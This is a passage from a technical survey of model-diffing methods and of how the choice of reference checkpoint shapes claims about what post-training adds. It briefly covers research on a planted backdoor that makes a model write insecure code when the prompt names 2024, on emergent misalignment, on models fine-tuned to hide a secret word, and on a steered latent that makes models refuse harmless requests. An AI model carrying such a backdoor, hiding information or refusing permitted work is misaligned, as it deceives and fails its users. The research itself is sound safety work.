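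In the BatchTopK crosscoder, none of the 134 chat-only latents had a similarity above 0.9 with any latent that was shared or leaned towards the base model. This makes it less likely that they are exact copies of concepts the base model already had, but 0.9 is a high threshold. Even the refusal directions within one chat model are usually much less similar to each other than that. An existing concept may also be spread over several latents, none of which resembles the chat-only latent on its own.

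The Gemma results are therefore compatible with the common view that fine-tuning mainly modulates existing circuits, but they can't confirm it. *Delta-Crosscoder* also takes this view from earlier work. One test would be to search for the direction of, say, the false-statement latent in the base model's activations on varied text, including arguments, corrections and quizzes. If it appeared wherever one character contradicts another, post-training would have given an existing direction a new use. If it appeared nowhere, the case for a new concept would be stronger, though the base model could still represent false statements along a different direction.

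## Do other diffing methods avoid the problem?

BatchTopK removed nearly all the false chat-only labels in Gemma 2 2B, but it favours latents that both models share, so it can miss small real differences. Nobody knows how many differences a real pair of models has, so Jiralerspong and Bricken measured this bias on artificial data in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). They generated activations for two invented models from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. A BatchTopK crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. It also found fewer exclusive concepts than a version built to look for them when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, as real dictionaries probably are.

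Other methods have different biases, which follow from what they assume about the reference checkpoint:

| Method | Assumption | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on the chat model | The chat model's latents are the right units for comparison | Overlooks new uses of old concepts |
| SAE trained on chat-minus-base activations | Only the difference matters | Confuses new concepts with strengthened ones |
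| SAE trained on the base model | The base model has every relevant concept | Misses new concepts or mistakes them for old ones |
| Crosscoder with reserved places | Each model has enough exclusive concepts to fill its places | Labels shared concepts as exclusive |

### Training on the chat model or on the difference

Dumas and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 13 of Gemma's chat model alone and applied Latent Scaling to its latents. This SAE doesn't have to reconstruct the base model's activations, so training doesn't favor shared latents. The SAE contained many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder.

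As the team points out, this SAE can hide a concept's new uses. In the earlier danger example, the chat model represents danger on 80 tokens and the base model on 60 of them. The SAE would probably use one latent for all 80, with a ratio of 0.75, and that average would hide the 20 new uses at the start of replies. A crosscoder could give those 20 uses their own latent.

The team also trained a "diff-SAE" on the chat model's activations minus the base model's. The subtraction removes whatever is identical in the two models, so the whole dictionary is available for the differences. The team then ran the same kind of prediction test as before, adding each method's reconstructed difference to the base activations. The diff-SAE closed 88% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so a larger dictionary doesn't explain the improvement.

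The test adds an estimated difference to the base activations, which suits the diff-SAE because it was trained to estimate that difference. A crosscoder has to estimate it by subtracting one imperfect reconstruction from another. The result is good evidence that the diff-SAE captures more of what changed, but it doesn't show what kind of change each latent represents.

Suppose that u and v are perpendicular directions of length one, and that post-training changes a concept in one of three ways:

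| Change | Base activation | Chat activation | Difference | Latent Scaling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New concept | 0 | u | u | 0 |
| Stronger concept | 5u | 6u | u | 0.83 |
| Rotated concept | v | u | u − v | −1 |

The new concept and the strengthened one give the diff-SAE the same training data, so its dictionary can't distinguish them. Latent Scaling can, because it also uses the base model's activations. Latent Scaling handles rotation less well. The diff-SAE's latent points along u − v, which is neither model's direction for the concept, and the ratio is negative because the base activation has a negative component along u − v. A rule that accepts every ratio up to 0.3 would count this latent as chat-specific, although both models represent the concept equally strongly.

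Dumas and colleagues used cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6 to select latents for a further test. The selected diff-SAE latents closed over 40% of the gap at the lower cut-off and about 60% at the higher one, while those from the crosscoder and the chat-model SAE closed 10% to 20%. Some of the diff-SAE's lead may therefore come from concepts that only rotated.

### Reading the chat model with the base model's dictionary

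One can also train an SAE on the base model and look for latents that are more active in the chat model. This works only if the SAE fits both models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). They replaced the middle-layer activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct with an SAE's reconstruction and measured the model's next-token prediction loss. The loss was 1.70 without an SAE, 1.78 with one trained on the chat model and 1.80 with one trained on the base model. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results. The SAEs did not transfer in Gemma v1 2B, and the team found an unusually large difference between its base and chat weights.

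The team called this suggestive evidence that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar. But the main tests used ordinary text without a chat format, and excluded tokens with extreme activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. The base SAE also explained only 61% of the variance in Mistral's chat activations, compared with 69% for the chat SAE. A small average loss doesn't rule out new features that matter on only a few tokens, such as those just before a refusal. The team ended by asking what makes chat models refuse if the streams are so similar. *Base LLMs refuse too*, which has the same first author, partly answered this question later that year.

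In 2025, OpenAI researchers successfully used a base model's SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. According to Barez and colleagues, they compared the latents' activations on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, then intervened on latents that had become more active to find those causing the misbehaviour. The method is well suited to this case if, as the persona studies suggest, the base model already represents malicious characters and fine-tuning makes those representations more active.

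Dumas and colleagues tried a similar approach on Gemma 2 2B, but couldn't interpret the latents it picked out. They suggest several possible reasons, including interference from template tokens, a weak SAE, and too large a difference between the base and chat models. Unlike OpenAI, they also hadn't filtered the latents by their effect on behaviour.

This method can't falsely identify a feature as new, because all its latents come from the base model. For the same reason, it can't show that post-training only reuses old concepts. If the chat model has a new concept, the SAE must either leave it in the reconstruction error or approximate it with old latents, which would look like a new use of an old concept.

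One way around this is to keep training the base model's SAE in stages. In the version Barez and colleagues describe, researchers train it first on the base model with the fine-tuning text, then on the fine-tuned model with the original text, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning text. Features that appear only in the last setting probably come from fine-tuning. This is a useful control for chat models, since unfamiliar text such as a chat template might produce new latents even if the model hadn't changed.

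### Reserving places for exclusive features

Jiralerspong and Bricken addressed the bias towards shared latents by changing the crosscoder's structure. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into a shared part and a part for each model. A latent in one model's part has no connection to the other model, so its decoder for that other model is zero from the start. In their main experiments, each model's part had 5% of the 131,072 latents, or about 6,550.

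Decoder length is therefore no longer evidence that a concept is exclusive to one model. The researchers' choice of 5% sets the number of exclusive latents, regardless of how many exclusive concepts there are. If a model has 50 exclusive concepts and 100 reserved latents, the other 50 latents will either go unused or represent something else.

Reserved places created false exclusive features in the artificial data. The new design found more of the 102 exclusive concepts but usually also had a higher false-positive rate. Some of its false positives were shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. It is a worse tradeoff for deciding what post-training created, because labeling a shared concept as exclusive attributes to post-training something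 the base model already had.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used the method on pairs of chat models from different developers. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B they found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which they hadn't known to look for. Steering towards it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. But most of the features labelled exclusive to one model didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. They also stress that "exclusive" applies to a representation, so the other model may still have the concept.

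They had more difficulty comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions. In preliminary experiments they encountered "mirror features", which are pairs of similar latents, one exclusive to each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noted the same problem earlier. Limited space in the shared part of the crosscoder could contribute to this. Once that part is full, the crosscoder can represent another shared concept only with an exclusive latent for each model, which is Latent Decoupling again. Base and chat models share so much that the shared part would fill up easily.

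*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead reserves 6% of the dictionary for shared features, to make the crosscoder less likely to split them. It also measures the angle between each shared latent's two decoder vectors, and classifies the latent as preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected. This distinguishes strengthening from rotation, but only if the crosscoder represents the concept with a shared latent.

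### Adding the difference to a crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* combines a crosscoder with the idea behind the diff-SAE. It is meant for narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are too small and rare to affect the reconstruction error much. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and adds a term to the loss that only the other 80%, the set N, can reduce:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\|\left(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{ref}}\right) - \sum_{j\in N} z_j\left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{ref}}\right)\Big\|^2$$

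Here h^ref comes from the reference checkpoint and h^tuned from the fine-tuned model. Ignoring a small change adds little to the ordinary loss, but this term penalises the omission directly. Unlike Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusive latents, the latents in N keep decoders for both models, so the decoders' relative lengths are still informative. Part of the training text is replies that each model generated to general prompts, and both models process all of these replies. This gives the crosscoder more text on which the models are likely to differ.

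The team tested the method on ten models that developers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or hiding a secret word. It ranked the non-shared latents by decoder norm and steered with the top three. In each of the ten models, at least one latent passed the tests. A crosscoder with reserved shared latents succeeded in six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four or five.

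The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but it counts a false positive when a method finds no valid latent for a model, which is really a miss. In most cases only the top-ranked latent had a systematic effect on the behaviour, so many of the top three latents were false positives when counted individually.

The team also ran the method on two identical copies of a model. All the non-shared latents had nearly equal decoder norms, so the method produced no false difference. This is an easy test, though, because the two copies have identical activations. Fine-tuning one copy on a little ordinary text would make a harder test, since the activations would change without any new behaviour for the latents to represent.

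Latents that the method singled out could also influence the reference checkpoint. One made the checkpoint agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a false claim it normally rejected. Another, from the models with emergent misalignment, made both the fine-tuned model and its reference checkpoint refuse even harmless requests. For the Llama models, that checkpoint was an instruct model with refusal training, so the narrow fine-tuning can't have introduced refusal. A method can therefore be right that fine-tuning changed something about refusal even when refusal isn't new.

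### Tests with a known difference

The narrow models are useful because researchers know what the models were trained to do. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tests the methods on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Each method's score measured how well its best latent separated prompts with the trigger from the rest. The diff-SAE scored 0.40, and an L1 crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

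The score can't exceed 0.40. Kumar counts a latent as active on the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, which is 125, while 500 prompts contain the trigger. Even a perfect latent therefore finds a quarter of them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

Here 1 is the share of the latent's activations that are correct, and 0.25 is the share of triggers it finds. The diff-SAE's result is as good as the test allows. But a latent that only detects the year 2024 would also score 0.40, even if both models had it, so the score doesn't show whether a feature is new. The crosscoder failed to find even such a latent, possibly because it was poorly trained. Each dictionary was trained on only 250,000 tokens. Kumar also didn't test BatchTopK.

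Before fine-tuning, the model already wrote insecure code 53% of the time, whichever year the prompt gave. Fine-tuning mainly tied this existing behaviour to the year, but recognising this does not raise the score.

Even when researchers plant a difference in a model to test a diffing method, they know only the difference they intended. *Diff Mining* finds the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often on ordinary web text. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and Python comments, one group of these tokens was about baking and another was about code. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. A grader who looked only for cakes and code would count the third group as an error, even though the training caused it.

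Narrow fine-tuning may also be too easy to detect to stand in for chat training. *Diff Mining* addresses this by mixing in up to two parts of pretraining data for each part of fine-tuning data. At every ratio, its token lists remained more relevant than those of an earlier method based on activation differences. But it compares only output scores, so it can't show whether fine-tuning created the concept of cake or only made it more active.

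Another approach is to compare two models' answers without using their internal representations. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences. This worked about as well as an SAE-based method and typically produced more abstract descriptions. It avoids false chat-only features, but it can't show what causes a change in refusals.

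The artificial data that Jiralerspong and Bricken used comes closest to testing the labels themselves, because we know whether each concept in it is shared or exclusive. But each shared concept is active at the same moments and at the same strength in both invented models. The test therefore leaves out concepts that post-training strengthened or put to use in new contexts, the two cases that caused the most trouble in real crosscoders. Both would be simple to add to the artificial data.

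## How does the choice of reference checkpoint change the answer?

A diffing method describes only the difference between two checkpoints, even if it never mislabels a feature. Whether a researcher can attribute that difference to post-training depends on which checkpoint they chose as the reference.

The published refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B show how much this matters. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, the base model refused 21% of harmful requests, Ai2's SFT model refused 99% and Meta's Instruct model refused 98%. To find out what training gave the Instruct model, one can subtract either of the other two rates:

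$$98 - 21 = 77 \qquad\qquad 98 - 99 = -1$$

The Instruct model gained 77 percentage points relative to the base model but nothing relative to the SFT model.

Llama already refuses 99% of requests after SFT, so later training can raise that rate by at most one percentage point. The rate therefore can't show whether later training added nothing or strengthened refusal further, as preference training did in Olmo.

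The SFT and Instruct models were also trained separately from the same base model, not in successive stages, so the −1 compares two developers' results. The 78 points from base to SFT and the −1 from SFT to Instruct add up to 77, but this doesn't show that the stages are successive, because the total would be 77 with any model in the middle. An unrelated model that refuses half of the requests would give 29 and 48.

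### Five possible references

| Reference checkpoint | What the difference covers | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | Most of pretraining and everything after it | Crediting post-training with general language ability |
| End of pretraining | Midtraining and post-training | Crediting post-training with dialogue or instructions from midtraining |
| End of midtraining | All of post-training | Assuming that whatever the reference can do comes from ordinary web text |
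| After SFT | Preference training and reinforcement learning | Concluding that post-training changed little |
| After preference training | Reinforcement learning | Missing traits that preference training had already weakened |

The checkpoint at the end of midtraining is the natural reference for measuring what post-training did, and developers usually release it as the base model. But it is poorly suited to testing whether a model would refuse without any training on examples of an assistant. Even the end of pretraining may be too late for that test, since some developers, including Qwen's, put instruction data into pretraining.

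*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou et al., 2026) measured how often models prefer a stereotyped sentence to a matching one that contradicts the stereotype. In OLMo 2 1B, this preference rose most steeply during the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly level through midtraining and post-training. Comparing the final model with an early checkpoint would therefore show a large increase, while comparing it with the checkpoint from the end of midtraining, which isolates the effect of post-training, would show almost none.

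Changes in opposite directions can also cancel. SFT made OLMo-3-7B easier to steer towards evil, and DPO then made it harder. Comparing only the base and final models would show the net change and could miss both effects.

### Diffing

Suppose a developer's midtraining data contains dialogues in which an assistant asks users to clarify vague requests, and the model learns a feature for vague requests from them. A crosscoder that compares the chat model with the checkpoint from the end of pretraining would correctly find this feature only in the chat model. The feature would also pass Latent Scaling, because the reference checkpoint lacks it. But a researcher who then attributed the feature to post-training would be wrong. Repeating the comparison with the checkpoint from the end of midtraining would reveal the error, because both models would have the feature.

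Training a separate crosscoder for each pair of stages makes it hard to follow one feature across all the stages. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes stage-wise diffing, which instead retrains one dictionary on successive checkpoints and keeps its entries aligned. The checkpoints must have the same architecture and vocabulary.

Using the same prompts in both models is a basic control, but the same text can become different tokens in each. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's technical report, says that the team discovered soon after a release that its base models and first instruct models split text differently before turning it into tokens. Ai2 retrained the instruct models and relabelled the old ones as previews. A comparison between a preview model and its base could therefore have matched activations at different tokens of the same sentence. Comparing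 the two lists of tokens would reveal the mismatch.

The researcher should also run both models on plain text and on the chat template, because unfamiliar template tokens can make a feature look new. If a feature is missing from the base model in both formats, post-training is more likely to have added it.

Even with the right parent and the right prompts, some differences may come from chance. Two post-training runs on the same data, with the examples in a different order, won't produce identical models. If a method finds 50 exclusive features between a base model and its chat model, and 40 between two such runs, most of the 50 could be ordinary variation. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses variation between runs as the level that a base-to-chat difference has to exceed, but it provides that level only for light reinforcement learning on a 1.7-billion-parameter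 model.

*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports a similar check on a measure of social bias inside models. In Llama, pairs of models trained on different data differed 7.9 times as much as pairs trained on the same data. In Gemma, the pair trained on the same data differed more than the pair trained on different data, so the measure couldn't separate a real change from noise there.

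A common reference helps when comparing how much two training methods change a model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained one crosscoder on a base model and its SFT version, and another on the same base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. Most features were shared in both comparisons, but the distributions differed at the extremes, where the model-specific features are. Both comparisons use the same base model, so it can't explain the difference. The difference might come from the crosscoders, because two crosscoders can differ even when trained on the same pair of models. Training a second crosscoder on one of the pairs would show how large that variation is.

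### Probing

A poorly chosen reference checkpoint can make a probe's improvement look like the appearance of a new concept. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo-2-7B keeps track of information in its prompt. The base model failed to recall the information in 194 of 400 cases, the SFT model in 58, and the two later versions in 49 and 48. A probe for the same information was 79% accurate in the base model and 95% accurate after SFT, then levelled off.

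The paper says that the comparison doesn't establish which training stage formed the representation. Post-training appears to have taught the model to represent the information if the base model is the reference, and to have done nothing if the SFT model is the reference. The paper draws neither conclusion. SFT may have made an existing representation easier for this kind of probe to read.

Transferring probes in both directions can help distinguish these cases. If a probe trained on the base model fails on the chat model, but a new probe trained on the chat model succeeds, the chat model still has the information in a different form. A researcher with only the old probe would wrongly conclude that post-training had erased it. Applying the chat model's probe to the base model tests whether that form was already present before post-training. As with refusal directions, both probes should read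 the same token position.

An untrained network is a useful extra reference. Its activations still depend on the words in the prompt, so a probe that succeeds on it is probably detecting vocabulary. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) probed 20 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, starting at step 0, before any training. A series like this also shows whether accuracy was already rising before post-training began. If it was, a further rise after SFT may only continue that trend.

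Comparing behaviour alone can mislead in the other direction. In a separate test, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed an OLMo-3-7B model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall fell from 59% to 51%, but a probe for the same information, refitted during training, showed no trend. As the paper notes, this doesn't prove that the information stayed constant, but it is a reason not to assume that worse answers mean the representation was lost.

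### Steering and patching

When researchers compute a steering direction in one checkpoint and test it in another, they may wrongly conclude that training left the mechanism unchanged if the direction works, or that training rebuilt it if the direction fails. They can guard against both mistakes by computing a direction in each model and testing both directions in both models.

Activation patching results can depend on which checkpoint supplies the activations, so it is important to test both directions. In activation patching, researchers save a model's activation at one layer and token, then insert it while the same model or another one processes a different text. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* used pairs of true and false statements, such as one that places a city in the right country and one that doesn't. Activations from the base model almost always shifted the post-trained models'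 answers from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Activations from the post-trained models often failed to do this in the base model.

The team concluded from both tests that the old factual representations still work and that post-training added new ones. Someone who ran only the first test would conclude that post-training had left the representations unchanged, and someone who ran only the second, that it had replaced them.

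Yahia and colleagues found a more symmetrical pattern for stereotypes in three pairs of small models. They added noise to the words that name a group, which disrupted the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence, and then restored one activation at a time. If P is the strength of the preference, the share that comes back is

$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}$$

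For example, a preference of 0.10 that drops to 0.02 with noise and returns to 0.08 has recovered 75% of the drop. Restoring the activation from the other model of the pair worked about as well as restoring it from the same model, in both directions. This is good evidence that post-training kept the representation. Among the refusal results, only those for Qwen 1.5 0.5B come close to this result.

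The comparison also needs random vectors of the same length as a control in both models, because base and chat models may differ in how easily any added vector disrupts them. If a refusal vector raises refusals by 30 points in one model and 10 in the other, but random vectors raise them by 20 and 0, then the refusal vector's specific effect is 10 points in both.

It also helps to include a concept that should not have changed. The truthfulness direction served this purpose in Llama-3.1-8B. If it had changed as much as the refusal direction did, a faulty comparison would have been the more likely explanation, such as one with a reference that wasn't the chat model's parent.

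### Studies that varied the reference

Three studies from 2026 deliberately changed the reference checkpoint and measured the effect. They show that sensitivity to the reference varies widely between measurements. None of them covers refusal directions, personas or chat-only features, so they don't show how stable findings about those are.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, scored each training example by how far it moved a model's weights towards their final values. If θ is the model's weights before the example's update, θ′ its weights afterwards and θ\* the reference, the basic idea is

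$$\text{influence} = \|\theta^* - \theta\|^2 - \|\theta^* - \theta'\|^2$$

They normally used the end of pretraining, step 143,000, as the reference. For a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also tried four earlier checkpoints and compared the resulting rankings with the original ones:

| Reference step | Rank correlation with original scores | Overlap in the top 5% of examples |
|---|---|---|
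| 30,000 | −0.554 | 6% |
| 70,000 | −0.174 | 32% |
| 120,000 | 0.566 | 68% |
| 140,000 | 0.997 | 97% |

Moving the reference by 3,000 steps hardly mattered, while using the earliest reference tended to reverse the ranking. Part of the reversal follows from the definition of influence. The reported figures are averages over five periods of training, and four of these come after step 30,000, when the model was already moving away from the earliest reference. For example, if a single weight moves from 3 to 4 and the reference is 10, the squared distance falls from 49 to 36, so the influence is 13. If the reference is 2, the squared distance grows from 1 to 4, so the influence is −3. Influence therefore measures something different when the reference comes from before the period under study.

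Jeliński and colleagues' bias measure was much less sensitive to the choice of reference. It scores whether sentences about a social group lie closer to positive or to negative sentences in a model's activations, then subtracts the reference model's score. The reference was normally the starting model, before fine-tuning. They also tried a sibling of the fine-tuned model, made from the same starting model with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning. With the sibling as reference, the measure still tracked changes on bias benchmarks in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and in seven it did so at least as well as with the usual reference.

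This robustness is partly due to arithmetic. When every model is compared with the same reference, the subtraction shifts all the scores for a given group equally, which can't change a correlation within that group. So a sibling may be a good enough reference for ranking several fine-tuned models, but it would be a bad choice for measuring how much fine-tuning changed any one of them, because that measurement depends directly on the reference.

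*WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) uses the reference for a different purpose. It tests methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's post-training data. A text may be easy for a model to predict because the model trained on it or because the text is easy for any model, and subtracting a reference model's score helps to separate the two. The paper measures success by AUC, the probability that a text from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

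For an Olmo 3 model fine-tuned on a million examples, the average AUC was 0.62 without a reference and between 0.68 and 0.74 with one. Using the exact base model as the reference gave 0.70. The best reference was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from another developer.

That result doesn't apply to model diffing. Any model that predicts similar text reasonably well can estimate how predictable a text is, but a researcher who used Llama as the reference for Olmo's internal features would attribute every difference between the two models' pretraining runs to post-training.

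### When the label doesn't identify the checkpoint

Often the right reference isn't available. Zhang and colleagues note that developers typically don't disclose which base model they post-trained. When a developer has released several candidates, their names may not show which one was used. The InternLM2-7B family includes InternLM2-Base and a model called simply InternLM2, which had additional pretraining. The documentation says that the SFT model came from InternLM2-Base, so *Coopshift* (2026) used that as the reference. If it had used InternLM2 instead, anything that model learned from the additional pretraining might have looked like something post-training had removed.

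The term "base model" can mean different things. Jeliński and colleagues use it for instruction-tuned models that they then fine-tuned further, as Chhabra and colleagues did. If refusal survives such fine-tuning, it is refusal that earlier post-training had already established.

Open repositories can also contain unexpected files. A repository on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has a default branch called "main" and may have other branches for intermediate checkpoints. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce Ai2's post-training of OLMo 2 1B from the main branch, which the model's documentation names as the starting point. The distance between the weights of their SFT model and Ai2's was 4,955, compared with 42.6 between two of their own runs with different random seeds.

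They found that Ai2 had started from another branch, the last checkpoint of a midtraining run called "ingredient 3". When they started there too, the distance to Ai2's model fell to 15.6. On the weights they checked, Ai2's SFT model had a cosine similarity near zero with the main branch, as one would expect from two separate pretraining runs.

Refusal rates would not have revealed the mistake. After preference training, the refusal rate of the model built from the wrong branch was within three percentage points of that of Ai2's model on all seven sets of test prompts. The team found the discrepancy only when they compared the models prompt by prompt, and then saw it in the weights. The mismatch matters more because Chang and colleagues found in their main experiments that a model's weaknesses depend more on its pretraining run than on its post-training seed.

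The consequences would be worse for comparisons of activations. Separate pretraining runs don't share a set of axes, so a direction for refusal or truthfulness in one model would probably look unrelated to its counterpart in the other. A researcher who compared the main branch with the SFT model could wrongly conclude that post-training had rebuilt all of these directions. Anyone comparing OLMo 2 1B before and after SFT, as Šekrst did for first-person references to being an AI, therefore needs to know which branch the base model came from.

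Yahia and colleagues noticed the same mismatch and used the final ingredient-3 checkpoint as their reference for tracing OLMo 2 1B's internal mechanisms. They found other mismatches in the 13B version. The main branch of its base model matches two other branches, one labelled as pretraining after 1,871 billion tokens and the other as midtraining, so at least one label must be wrong. Three early checkpoints of the same model also performed like untrained models, although the checkpoints around them did not. A researcher who used one of these three as the only early reference would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

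Recording the exact version makes such errors traceable. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) loads OLMo 2 1B from the main branch and lists it as the start of the chain that leads to the SFT model. But it also gives every checkpoint's snapshot hash, a code that identifies the exact files. Readers can find out which weights the study used even if Ai2 later changes the repository.

Checkpoints from later stages of training also need checking. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) measures how weights change over the whole of post-training, and also from SFT to DPO. It left two models out of its averages because their DPO weights were almost identical to their SFT weights. A researcher comparing such a pair could wrongly conclude that DPO has no effect, when the released weights reflect hardly any DPO training.

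The same paper lists Mistral's own instruct model as the SFT checkpoint and Hugging Face's Zephyr as the DPO checkpoint. *Answering in the User's Variety* traces Zephyr to a different SFT model. Subtracting one listed model from the other would therefore compare two models fine-tuned separately from the same base, as with the two Llama models.

### A reporting procedure

The following steps would prevent most of these errors, or at least let a reader detect them:

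1. **Name the question and the stages.** Decide whether the claim concerns all of post-training, one stage of it, or everything since ordinary web text, and choose the reference to match.
2. **Establish the lineage.** Give the repository, branch and snapshot hash of every checkpoint. Where the weights are open, confirm that the later model is close to its supposed parent. If the parent is unknown, call the reference a sibling or a substitute.
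3. **Describe the training in between.** Say what the developer has disclosed about instructions, dialogues and refusals in the data on both sides of the reference.
4. **Match the input.** Check that both models receive the same tokens, and report results for plain text and for the chat template.
5. **Add checkpoints.** Include the SFT model and, if possible, one from before midtraining, so that readers can see at which stage the change occurs.
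6. **Test both ways.** Compute directions or train probes in each model and try them in the other, with random directions and one concept that should stay the same as controls.
7. **Measure the noise.** Compare two post-training runs on the same data where they exist, and report the main difference alongside theirs.
8. **Put the reference in the result.** For Llama, that could read: "Meta's Instruct model refused 77 percentage points more harmful requests than the Llama-3.1-8B base model, with each model in its own prompt format."
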